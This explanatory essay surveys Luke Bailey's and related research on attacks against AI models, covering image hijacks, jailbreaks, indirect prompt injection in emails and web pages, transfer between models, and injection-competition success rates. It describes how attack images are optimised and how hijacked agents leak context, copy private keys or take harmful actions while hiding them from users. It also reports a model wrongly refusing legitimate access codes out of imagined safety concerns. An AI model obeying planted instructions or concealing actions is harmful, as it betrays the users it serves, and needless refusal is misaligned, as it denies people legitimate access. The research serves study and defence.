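# What Luke Bailey's attack research implies for the robustness of deployed AI models

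## Luke Bailey's papers and the terms they use

The computer scientist Luke Bailey studies how attackers make AI models misbehave and how developers might make the models harder to attack. According to *Luke Bailey*, the Future of Life Institute's profile of him as a fellow, he earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and mathematics and a master's in computer science at Harvard, did research with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and then began a PhD at Stanford. On his homepage, which dates from the first year of his PhD, he describes an interest in making AI models safer and more robust. A model is robust to the extent that it keeps behaving as its developers intended when someone chooses inputs to break it.

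Most of this work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which take in text and produce more text in response. Developers turn a model into a product largely by writing instructions for it in ordinary prose. The model receives these instructions together with the user's request and any document the user wants handled, and engineers call this combined text its context. Many of the attacks in Bailey's papers exploit this arrangement.

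Five papers matter most for models that companies have already deployed:

- *Image Hijacks* is about pictures that take control of a model. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, built such pictures and tested them on an open model. Bailey and Euan Ong are joint first authors. The paper first appeared in 2023 and came out at the International Conference on Machine Learning the following year.
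- For a study of attacks that people write by hand, Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Tensor Trust*, ran an online game in which players attacked and defended a language model. Bailey is fifth of twelve authors. He worked on the game and the write-up, and came up with the idea of what the paper's benchmarks (its standard tests) should measure.
- Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, asked whether a picture built to attack one model also works on another, and found that it mostly does not. Bailey is third of sixteen authors.
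- The first survey of what developers publish about their AI agents covers 67 systems as they stood at the end of 2024. It is the work of Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, with Bailey second of fifteen authors.
- A year later Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, covered fewer systems, 30, in more depth. Bailey is one of nine authors and helped to annotate the agents and curate the data.

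Bailey's Harvard bachelor's thesis, *Misuse of AI Through Adversarial Attacks* (2024), is the closest thing to a statement by him alone, though much of it is joint work. In it, he asked whether people can do harm with current models by feeding them hostile inputs, and firmly concluded that they can. He chose the subject because almost every AI system has to let its users supply some input, so if hostile inputs work at all, most systems are exposed. The chapters on images and on the game draw on the first two papers above, and Bailey credits the co-authors of both by name.

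Bailey has continued to publish on attacks. ML Anthology's *Bailey, Luke* page lists him as first author of a 2026 conference paper on getting past defences that operate on a model's internal activations. He also works on training methods with no direct link to security. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that sets itself practice problems in formal mathematics.

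### An assistant that reads email

Bailey and colleagues motivate their attacks with a hypothetical personal assistant, and a version that handles email can illustrate nearly all their terms. The assistant can read its owner's mailbox and send replies. It is built on a language model, which by itself only produces text. When a message arrives, ordinary software copies it into the model's context beside the developer's instructions and the owner's request. A second piece of software, a parser, then searches the model's output for anything formatted as a command, such as an instruction to send a given message to a given address, and runs it.

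Some of the model's text output is conversation and some of it triggers actions, so an attacker who controls the text controls both. The assistant also combines private data, material from strangers, and the power to act for its owner, each of which is fairly harmless alone. Bailey and colleagues expected economic pressure to push developers towards this combination, because an assistant without it is much less useful.

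They were writing in 2023. By the end of 2025, businesses could buy products that worked this way. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 products they studied let a business deploy agents that start work when an event occurs, such as a new email arriving, and finish the task with no human involved.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

People often run these two attacks together. The email assistant shows why they differ, because the attacker is a different person in each.

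In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. Developers use safety training to teach models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with such a request anyway. Suppose the owner of the mailbox asks the assistant to write a message that will trick a colleague out of a password, and the model refuses. The owner then rewords the request or attaches a doctored picture, and the model complies. The message breaks the developer's rules and could harm the colleague, but the assistant has done what its user wanted.

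Prompt injection is text that overrides the instructions of a system's designer or user. Sometimes the user types it. Toyer and colleagues give the example of someone who enters a search query that makes an email search tool reveal its developer's instructions, in order to build a copycat product. The more worrying form is indirect, where a third party attacks the user by placing the text in content that the model reads, such as a web page or an email. In another of their examples, a spammer sends a message telling the search tool always to list that message first. An assistant that can send mail could do more harm. If a stranger emails instructions to send back a copy of the mailbox, the assistant could follow them when the owner makes an ordinary request for a summary of the morning's email.

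An assistant should forward mail when its owner asks. The request isn't harmful in itself, so a model that has learned to refuse dangerous topics has no particular reason to refuse it, even when it comes from someone else. Toyer and colleagues therefore concluded that models need better ways to tell "instructions", which they should follow, from "data", which they should only process.

In practice the techniques overlap. Toyer and colleagues adapted some of the injection attacks from their game to jailbreak commercial chatbots. Bailey's thesis offers a single set of formal definitions, the Interaction Context Framework, that covers prompt injections, jailbreaks and the older attacks on programs that sort inputs into categories. Informally, all three use an input that makes a model act in ways its developers did not intend.

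### Images as a way in

The term "adversarial example" comes from the older attacks. It means an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a model misbehave, often too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers first studied adversarial examples on image classifiers, where the usual result is a wrong label. A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input. The result can be much worse in a VLM because the output is free text and, in an assistant, possibly a command.

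An image hijack is an adversarial image that makes a VLM behave as an attacker chose, whatever the user types. Bailey and colleagues define it as follows. Let $M(x, c)$ be the model's output for an image $x$ and a text context $c$. The attacker picks a target behaviour $B$, a rule that assigns a desired output to every context, and then looks for one image $\hat{x}$ such that

$$M(\hat{x}, c) \approx B(c) \quad \text{for every context } c \text{ in a set } C.$$

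The phrase "for every context" matters because an attacker who hides a hijack in a newsletter's banner cannot know whether the reader will ask the assistant to summarise the newsletter, translate it or draft a reply. $B$ is a rule rather than a fixed sentence, so the target output can depend on what the user wrote. In the paper's leak-context attack, the target output is a command that emails the user's text to the attacker. This is an indirect attack on the user that uses a picture instead of written instructions. The definition also covers a jailbreak, if $B$ answers harmful requests with compliance.

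A separate limit determines how visible the tampering is. For an attack that has to pass as an ordinary picture, Bailey and colleagues start from a normal image and cap how much each colour value in each pixel can change. For one that resembles an advertisement on a web page, they let the attacker change only a square patch. A user trying to jailbreak their own assistant needs neither limit, since the picture doesn't have to look normal to anyone.

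### What the attacker can see

An attacker has white-box access when they can use the model's internal parameters, and black-box access when they can only send inputs and read outputs. The thesis divides its experiments by these two types of access.

White-box access is powerful because it lets the attacker compute gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would shift the model's output. The attacker adjusts the pixels to bring the output closer to the one they want, and repeats this thousands of times if necessary. They can do all this before sending any messages if the email assistant runs on a model whose parameters anyone can download, but they cannot compute the gradients if it runs on a closed commercial model.

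Written attacks don't require any of that. Tensor Trust players had black-box access to a closed OpenAI model and could not see the instructions they were trying to override. They worked by trial and error and by copying one another.

Transfer is the success of an attack on a model it was not built against. An attacker without white-box access to a closed model can build an image on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish transfer from universality, which is success across many different prompts on the same model. For example, a newsletter banner that defeats one assistant whatever its user types is universal, but it may have no effect on a different assistant. How much the white-box results mean for closed products therefore depends on whether image attacks transfer.

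### Agents, success rates and system cards

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending email or running commands, with little supervision. There is no agreed stricter definition, and neither Agent Index offers one. Casper and colleagues instead look for a combination of four properties: the system can reach a goal without precise directions, affects the world with little or no human mediation, acts as if pursuing an objective, and makes plans and carries them out step by step. Staufer and colleagues use a similar list with firmer thresholds. For instance, an agent must reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and be able to change things on a computer as well as read them.

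They also grade autonomy by the role left to the user, on a five-step scale from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. An approver of the email assistant's work reads each reply before it goes out and has some chance of catching one that a stranger has planted, while an observer may learn of it afterwards.

A system's attack surface is the set of inputs through which an attacker can influence it. For a plain chatbot, that is little more than the user's text box. The email assistant's attack surface also includes every message in the mailbox, every attachment, every picture inside a message and, if it can follow links, any web page.

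Researchers measure attacks by their attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under a stated test. The test varies between papers and even within one, so their percentages cannot be compared directly. Bailey and colleagues count a leak-context attack as a success only if the model produces a valid email command containing the user's text. For jailbreaks, they judge by hand whether the model made a reasonable effort to do the harmful thing. Schaeffer and colleagues had another language model score how harmful and how useful the answers were. Toyer and colleagues instead report how often a model resists attacks and how often it still lets in someone with the right password, because a model that refused everyone would otherwise look perfectly secure.

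A system card is a developer's published report on the testing and risks of a model or agent. Many cards describe only the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues looked for cards on the agent itself because, in their view, safety-relevant behaviour comes from planning, tools and memory as well as from the model. A model's card might include how often the model refuses to write a fraudulent message but not what happens once it can read and send email.

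### The argument in three claims

Together the five papers support an argument that runs like this:

1. More input channels and more agents give attackers more ways in.
2. Training does not close them.
3. Developers should therefore disclose more about how they test and protect what they deploy.

No single paper states the whole argument. *Image Hijacks* supports the first claim most directly. It presents image input as a new route for attack and expects the problem to grow as assistants gain access to more data and tools. It also supplies much of the second claim, arguing that years of work on adversarial examples in computer vision offer no easy way to eliminate such attacks. *Tensor Trust* supports the second claim less directly, because its main conclusion is that clever prompting cannot yet prevent unwanted behaviour, and prompting is different from training. The transfer study partly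 weakens the first claim, because an attack that works only on the model it was built for is a narrower route for attack.

The third claim comes from the Agent Indexes. Casper and colleagues call disclosure a key first step in governing agents, and Staufer and colleagues suggest that voluntary reporting is not enough. Both groups base their views on how little developers publish about safety, without running attack experiments of their own. The "therefore" linking the third claim to the other two is an inference from reading the papers together.

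The record of who did what is a reason not to treat the argument as Bailey's, although he is the only person named on all five. Leon Staufer, Stephen Casper and Noam Kolt wrote the text of the 2025 index, including its remarks on policy. All nine authors reviewed it, but Bailey is credited with the annotation and the data. In his thesis abstract, he argues that the attacks are real and that current models do badly against them, but he makes no recommendation about disclosure.

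## Whether new input channels and agents give attackers more ways in

If a developer adds image input to a text-only model and changes nothing else, every text attack that worked before still works, because the attacker can leave the image out. The new channel therefore can't reduce the attacks available, but only experiments can show how much it adds to them.

Adding image input can also change how a model handles text, because developers often make a VLM by training an existing language model further on pictures. Bailey and colleagues worked mainly with LLaVA, an open VLM based on the Llama 2 chat model. When they paired harmful requests with an ordinary picture of the Eiffel Tower, LLaVA complied with 4% of them. They suspect that the extra training undid some of the safety training. If so, LLaVA was a little weaker than the original chat model even before anyone tampered with a picture.

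### Training the picture instead of the model

In Behaviour Matching, the method behind image hijacks, the attacker adjusts the image and keeps the model's parameters fixed, which is the reverse of ordinary training.

The attacker starts with a long list of things a user might type and pairs each with the output they want. They then follow the gradient towards those outputs, trimming back any change to the pixels that exceeds the chosen limit. Over many rounds this approximates

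$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x} \sum_{c \in C} \mathcal{L}\big(M(x, c),\, B(c)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives the desired output a low probability. The sum runs over the whole set of prompts $C$, so a picture that works for only one phrasing scores badly. For the leak attack, Bailey and colleagues trained on 52,000 instructions and tested on 1,000 others.

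Some behaviours are hard to write out as a list of outputs. To make LLaVA answer as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, Bailey and his colleagues used a variant called Prompt Matching. They instructed the model in writing to believe this, recorded the probability it assigned to each possible next word, and trained an image to produce the same probabilities without the instruction. They needed the full probabilities because the false fact doesn't change the wording of most answers, such as the answer to a question about the capital of the United States.

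### Results on LLaVA

Each colour value in a picture runs from 0 to 255, and the first column gives the most that any value may change.

| Limit on change | Output a chosen sentence | Leak the context | Jailbreak | Believe a false fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
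| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Unaltered picture | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Text attack | 13.5% | 0% | 82% | not tested |

Three of the attacks work well at 4/255 and almost entirely fail at 2/255. The false-fact attack is much weaker. The abstract of *Image Hijacks* gives a success rate above 80% for all four types and describes the changes as small, but the false-fact images passed 80% only when the size of the changes had no limit. That test had only 20 questions. The images that did work had a fairly deep effect. For example, when asked which river runs beside the Eiffel Tower, the model named the Tiber.

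The text attack was the strongest automated one the researchers knew of. It searches for 32 tokens (word fragments, usually gibberish) to add to the user's prompt, and LLaVA converts a picture into the same number of tokens, so the comparison is reasonably fair. However, the first column overstates the images' advantage, because an output counted only if it matched the chosen sentence exactly, and most of the text attack's failures contained the sentence followed by some stray words. The gap on jailbreaks is ten requests out of a hundred. Images have the clearest advantage in leaking the context, where the text attack never produced a valid command.

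An attack is harder when the attacker controls only part of the image. A square patch covering 7% of the image made the model output the attacker's chosen sentence 95% of the time, but made it leak its context only 4% of the time. Raising the leak rate to 92% required a patch about three times as large. When the patch could appear anywhere in the image, it had to cover about half the image to force the chosen sentence reliably.

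### Whether compression would stop it

One objection is that the attack depends on detail people don't notice, which image compression discards. A developer could compress every picture heavily before the model receives it and lose little of practical use.

Bailey and colleagues tested this on their chosen-sentence images, using JPEG compression and, separately, random noise. The objection has some force against the subtlest images, since images allowed larger changes held up better. But the movable patches survived high levels of both. During training, these patches had developed shapes that look like text and objects, which compression is designed to preserve. The researchers did not try to make their images withstand compression, and an attacker who expects it can include it in the training. These small, preliminary tests suggest that compression would force attackers to use more conspicuous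 images but would not stop the attacks.

### The main objection is transfer

All these results are white-box, meaning the attacks were built with access to the model's weights. Attackers don't have the weights of closed models, so a hijack threatens people who use those models only if it also works on models other than the one it was built for.

The first paper's tests support this objection. Images trained on LLaVA worked 0% of the time on another open model, BLIP-2, and images trained on BLIP-2 worked 0% of the time on LLaVA. Bailey and colleagues then trained one image on both LLaVA and a third model, InstructBLIP. It worked 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but still 0% on BLIP-2. The loss on BLIP-2 did fall, from about 5 to between 3 and 4, and they suggested that training on a larger group of models might produce an image that works on models outside the group.

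Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether jailbreak images transfer between vision-language models (VLMs). They attacked 30 VLMs one at a time and then three groups of eight, covering more than 40 models in total. Every image broke every model it was trained on and essentially none of the others. Breaking eight models at once took about as many steps as breaking one. Safety training did not slow the attack, which broke models with and without it in under 500 steps. For anyone deploying an open model, these results are more worrying than the first paper's because they show the white-box weakness in dozens of models instead of a handful.

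Attack images did transfer between near-copies of a model. When the target had started from the same parameters as the attacked model and differed only in some extra training data, the score for harmful and useful answers rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Training the images on eight "highly similar" models brought the score on most targets close to 87.5%. The images still transferred poorly to one kind of near-copy, in which the developers had first trained only the connector, the component that passes image information to the language model.

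Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly do not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible, and they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated methods. They suggest that images may offer too many possibilities. Their text benchmark, a 20-token attack, has around $10^{100}$ possible values, while one of their images has about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$. With so many possible images, it may be easy to find one that works on any particular set of models but not on others.

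### Why text attacks travel and image attacks mostly don't

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. Two models may give similar answers to the same text while encoding it differently internally. An attack on the shared input can work on both models, but an attack on one model's internal representation relies on an encoding that the other doesn't use. They argue that image attacks on a typical VLM are of the second kind, because the connector turns each picture into a set of numbers and inserts them directly into the language model.

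They prove the point for a simple case. One model computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its representation of the input, a list of $H$ numbers, and $w$ is a fixed set of weights. A second model uses the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{T}w$, where $Q$ is a random rotation (possibly with a reflection). The rotations cancel, so both models give the same output for every input, and any change to the input has the same effect on both.

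Now suppose the attacker adds a small change $\delta$ to the representation instead. The first model's output moves by $w \cdot \delta$, so the most damaging choice is for $\delta$ to point along $w$. The same $\delta$ moves the second model's output by $w \cdot Q\delta$. The share of the harm that carries over is

$$R = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\lVert w \rVert^2} = \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and its rotated copy. A random rotation sends $w$ in a random direction, so $R$ behaves like one coordinate of a random arrow of length 1 in $H$ dimensions. The squares of the $H$ coordinates add up to 1, which makes a typical coordinate about $1/\sqrt{H}$ in size. The exact average size approaches

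$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

With $H = 4{,}096$, a realistic width for a language model, this is about 0.012, so on average 1.2% of the harm carries over. The attacker's prospects are worse than that figure suggests, because $R$ is as likely to be negative as positive, and when it is negative, the change pushes the second model the opposite way. By the paper's bound, the chance that even a tenth of the harm carries over is less than three in a billion.

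Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation, so their experiments matter more than the formula. They optimised a text attack on pairs of VLMs from the same family, between which image attacks had failed to transfer, and tested it on 14 others. It succeeded up to 100% of the time on some and not at all on others. They also attacked the internal representations of 13 versions of one Llama 3 model, each with slightly different further training. These attacks did transfer, and the versions had almost identical representations. When they attacked the image information in VLMs after it had passed through the connector, the attack transferred there too. This suggests that the connector is the barrier, which is consistent with the failure of Schaeffer and colleagues' attack on a near-copy.

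The barrier protects closed models with private representations. It should protect a product built by lightly retraining an open model much less, because the attacker can download the original. Gupta and colleagues mention a hypothesis that models' representations become more alike as the models grow. If so, the barrier would weaken over time.

### Images that do affect closed models

By October 2026, attackers could reliably change what closed models report seeing. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) altered each picture by at most 16/255 so that five open image models would represent it like a different picture. They then asked closed models to describe the altered pictures. Across six commercial models, an average of 75.0% of the descriptions matched the other picture.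 Across five newer models, tested in August 2026, the average was 66.7%, ranging from 55.7% for GPT-5.6-Luna to 81.2% for Gemini-3.7-Flash. In a smaller test, JPEG compression only lowered the average from 85.5% to 80.3%.

The attack by Jia and colleagues differs from an image hijack. Bailey and colleagues wrote in their own paper that earlier transferable attacks had altered the data in a picture, whereas they wanted to hide instructions in it. Jia and colleagues used one fixed request for a short description, and none of their images contained instructions. A false description can still do harm, for example if an agent approves a purchase based on a product photo. But causing a model to make a mistake gives the attacker much less than control over its output.

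Other work falls between the two. In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) laid a faint line of text over each picture, added a subtle disturbance to strengthen it, and tried to make closed models produce the attacker's sentence instead of a caption. They report success on 81% of images for Gemini-2.5, 53% for GPT-5 and 7% for Claude-4.5. However, they set a low threshold for success. A judging model had to rate the output's similarity to the target above 0.3, on a scale that appears to run to 1, and the average for GPT-5 was 0.249. The result weakens any claim that images cannot carry words into a closed model, but it doesn't show a closed assistant issuing a command.

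In *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used images to make open models answer a different question from the one the user asked. The images transferred 66.36% of the time on average, and at least 81% of the time to BLIP-2, the model on which the two-model hijack had failed. Against the more recent Qwen2.5-VL, they worked only 13% to 29% of the time, even when the researchers built them on its immediate predecessor. The attacker in this study also knew the user's exact prompt in advance, and the substitute question was usually about what animal was in the picture. Answering "sheep" is close to misperceiving the image, which may be why it transfers so much better than an email command.

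### What agents add

The email assistant is dangerous because it reads untrusted data, has access to private data and can act. Removing these abilities one at a time shows how each adds to the danger.

- Without untrusted data, a stranger has no way to deliver the picture. The owner can still jailbreak the assistant, but nobody else can reach it. It also can't browse the web or read incoming mail.
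- If the agent holds no private data, there is nothing to steal. A hijacked agent could still delete files, spend money or send spam.
- An assistant that cannot act can only put text on its user's screen. That text might include a false claim or a malicious link, but the attack then fails unless the user falls for it.

Stealing data automatically, as in the leak-context attack, therefore requires all three, while other harms require fewer. Cutting off untrusted data protects most completely against strangers, but it also sacrifices the most usefulness, since much of an agent's value comes from reading things its owner didn't write.

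In *MIP against Agent* (2025), Aichberger, Paren and colleagues tested image attacks on open agents that use screenshots to operate a Windows computer. They placed a doctored patch covering about a seventh of the screen in a desktop background or a social media post. A patch trained on a single task and screenshot never worked on a different screen. Patches trained on 12 tasks and 12 screenshots worked on unfamiliar tasks and layouts every time when the model always chose its most likely output, and 75% to 90% of the time when it sampled with normal randomness. One patch hijacked three Llama models at once but failed on a fourth, which was an earlier training stage of one of the three. Aichberger and colleagues argue that if agents become as popular as chatbots, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers.

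They counted an attack as successful when the model wrote out the malicious program. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked whether anything on the computer then changed. While doing a harmless job, their agents visited a web page containing a patch meant to make them copy a private key, alter a settings file, stop a service or do something similar. They ran 600 cases across five open models. The model produced the target text in 84.5% of cases, the agent's software accepted it as an action in 47.0%, and the intended damage occurred in 20.3%. In one successful case, the agent copied the file and went back to its original task, so a user who checked only the finished job would have seen nothing wrong.

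Results for individual models varied widely around the average. The damage occurred in 55.8% of cases with the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, and in none with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, although UI-TARS produced the target text every time. UI-TARS mostly failed because it clicked in the wrong places and repeated actions, so its score reflects a lack of skill more than any defence, and a more competent agent with the same weakness might cause the damage more often. However, the harmless tasks all required the agent to open a terminal, which probably made the attacker's command easier to carry out.

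Liu and colleagues trained each patch on the model it attacked, so their result doesn't cover closed agents. The patches were also fragile. In a control test, one worked in 11 of 12 attempts at its trained position but in none of 96 attempts at nearby positions.

Closed agents are at greater risk from content that any model can read. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) describes an attack that adds ordinary-looking icons to a screenshot to draw the agent's clicks to the wrong place. An attacker can find effective icons by trial and error, without access to the model's parameters. Across 19 models from eight families, the attack lost almost nothing in transfer, with a gap of about one percentage point between its two variants on each model they shared. That gap measures how well the attack transfers, not how often it succeeds, but it is what Gupta and colleagues' account would predict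 for content that every model takes in as shared data. Any model can also read written injections, which people have already used successfully against agents built on leading models. An agent that reads more web pages and messages gives attackers more places to put such content, whether or not anyone ever makes an image hijack work on a closed model.

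## How far training protects a deployed model

Many injected instructions get past safety training because they look harmless. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One email, disguised as marketing, contains an instruction to mark another email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user then misses the deadline.

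The model has to notice who is giving such an instruction in order to refuse it. Developers can train for that too, but it is a separate skill from refusing harmful requests, and a model can improve at one while getting worse at the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was the company's most robust so far on an outside benchmark of indirect injections, yet gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did.

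### The Tensor Trust bank

In the 2023 game Tensor Trust, players tried to steal money from each other's accounts, each protected by a language model. To defend an account, a player wrote an opening instruction and a closing instruction and chose an access code. The model had to reply "access granted" to that code and nothing else. Attackers entered their text where the code would go, between the two instructions. If the text made the model reply "access granted", the attacker took a share of the defender's money, and otherwise the defender earned a little.

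Players wrote 46,457 defences and 126,808 attacks, 69,906 of them distinct. Toyer and colleagues built two benchmarks from these. The first has 775 hijacking cases, in which the attacker tries to get in without the code, and the second has 569 extraction cases, in which the attacker tries to make the model reveal it.

Both benchmarks measure a model's resistance, which is the share of attacks that fail, and its validity, which is the share of accounts that still open when someone enters the right code.

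| Model | Hijacking: resistance | Hijacking: validity | Extraction: resistance | Extraction: validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.3% | 81.7% | 69.1% | 89.5% |
| Claude 2.0 | 53.1% | 52.7% | 50.9% | 53.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7B | 66.1% | 19.1% | 44.9% | 17.4% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 70B | 50.1% | 45.4% | 18.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18.4% | 89.2% | 12.3% | 91.1% |

The small Llama model has the second-best resistance to hijacking in this table, but it also rejected the correct code four times out of five. Toyer and colleagues attribute this partly to imagined safety concerns. In one case, the model rejected a correct code on the grounds that it would be unethical to deny someone access over something as personal as a password. Safety training probably improved the model's security score by making it refuse legitimate users as well as attackers.

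These percentages are not real-world rates, because Toyer and colleagues kept an attack only if it beat at least two of three reference models. GPT-3.5 Turbo was one of the three, so the selection itself made its resistance low. The other models also faced attacks already selected for strength.

The models tested in the paper are long out of date, but its diagnosis that models cannot reliably tell instructions from data has held up better. Labeling developer and user messages separately does little unless the model has learned to act on the labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo already had such labels, but when Toyer and colleagues rearranged them, the results barely changed, and no arrangement was enough to stop human-written attacks.

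### A competition against 13 models

Dziemian and colleagues tested how much better newer models do. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which people planted text in emails, code files and web pages for agents to read. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

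Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates would be higher if they included attempts in which the model took the harmful action but didn't conceal it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. More robust models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts.

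General capability does not explain the 17-fold gap between models well. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success with scores on a test of difficult science questions and found only a weak correlation (−0.31), which could easily be chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on one and 4.8% on the other. The developer and its training methods seemed to matter more. This is good evidence that training helps and that waiting for more capable models is not a substitute for it.

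Training a model to resist injections does not guarantee that it will. The open models, including Meta's SecAlign-70B, which was built to resist injections, generally did worse than the Claude and GPT families. It is hard to say how much worse SecAlign-70B would have done without that training.

The organisers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus. So better training seems to stop the easy attacks first and leave weaknesses that most models share. One family of nearly identical attacks, which presented the conversation as a simulation, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

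Several features of the competition made the attackers' job easier than usual. They could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organisers asked vendors to turn off their extra filters. Most models also ran without extended reasoning, the step-by-step working a model does before it answers. But in the replay, reasoning cut the success rate against Kimi K2 only from 35% to 30%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last even with reasoning on. One feature made the job harder, because attackers had only one turn and could not build up to a request gradually.

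Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, and its models did best. Participants saw only anonymised model names, which limits the scope for favouritism, but some developers may already train on similar scenarios.

### What repetition does to a low rate

A rate of 0.5% sounds safe until an attacker tries more than once. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

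$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{100} \approx 0.39.$$

If each attempt independently has an 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is above 99.9%. An attacker can send 100 emails for almost nothing, and a popular assistant reads far more than 100 messages from strangers.

The 39% assumes that attempts succeed independently, which is doubtful because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Across about 12,000 attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 failed in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Suppose those 13 were equally easy and attackers spread their attempts evenly over all 37. Each attempt on one of the 13 would then succeed 1.4% of the time, and 100 attempts on it would have a 76% chance of at least one success. Attempts on the other 24 would always fail, so the average chance across all 37 would be 27%.

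The attempts also resembled one another because participants reused templates that had worked, and repeating a bad idea 100 times does not give an attacker 100 independent chances. However, many successful attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the same model, so success depends partly on luck and even an identical message may be worth sending twice. Attackers can also learn from their failures, which would raise their odds, but the competition shows no strong sign of this overall, as successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts.

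In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, attacks were much more likely to succeed when repeated, according to figures VentureBeat reports from the model's February 2026 system card. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the rate without safeguards would have passed 99% within 24 attempts, so some targets evidently were compromised quickly while others resisted every attempt. The 78.6% and 57.1% figures match 11 and 8 successes out of 14, so the test may have been small.

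In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. A single injection success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 would therefore mean very little without the setting and the number of attempts. Even zero successes in 200 independent attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%.

### Results from the newer models

Developers have brought the rates down further during 2026. OpenAI tested its GPT-5.6 models with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions. In OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, the average failure rate was 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

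The tests differ, so the 75-fold gap between Sol's two figures is only a rough guide. The gap is still in the expected direction, because the suspicious text in a direct attack comes from a known place, the user's message, while in an indirect attack it sits inside material that the model must read closely to do its job. OpenAI's percentages cover its own test environments and don't measure the probability that a real product will be breached.

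Anthropic's models show a similar decline. The agency Digital Applied (2026), drawing on the system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive injections, which the attacker adjusts in response to the target, succeeded against coding agents 0.41% of the time with Fable 5 and 2.09% with Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.6 had a perfect score in its coding test, probably because that test was easier, so it is safer to compare models within one system card than across several.

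Progress has also been uneven. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark but fell between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on coding and computer-use safety tests. In September, OpenAI credited new robustness training with making GPT-6 Astra significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. That result concerns users who want forbidden help, and it is much weaker evidence that the model resists malicious instructions in strangers' emails.

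In August 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). If "secure" means that attacks never work, the later results don't contradict him. If it means that attacks fail often enough for a given job, whether a system is secure now depends on the job. An attack success rate of 0.41% may be tolerable for an agent that suggests code edits for a programmer to review, but intolerable for one that can empty a bank account.

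### The comparison with image classifiers

Bailey and colleagues warned that image hijacks could remain a problem for years if they were as hard to fix as attacks on image classifiers. Researchers had already spent years trying to make classifiers robust, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracked the results. One of its tests uses small pictures in ten categories and lets an attacker change each colour value by up to 8/255. The best robust accuracy, meaning the share of pictures a classifier still labels correctly under attack, rose only from 65.88% in October 2020 to 70.69% in August 2023.

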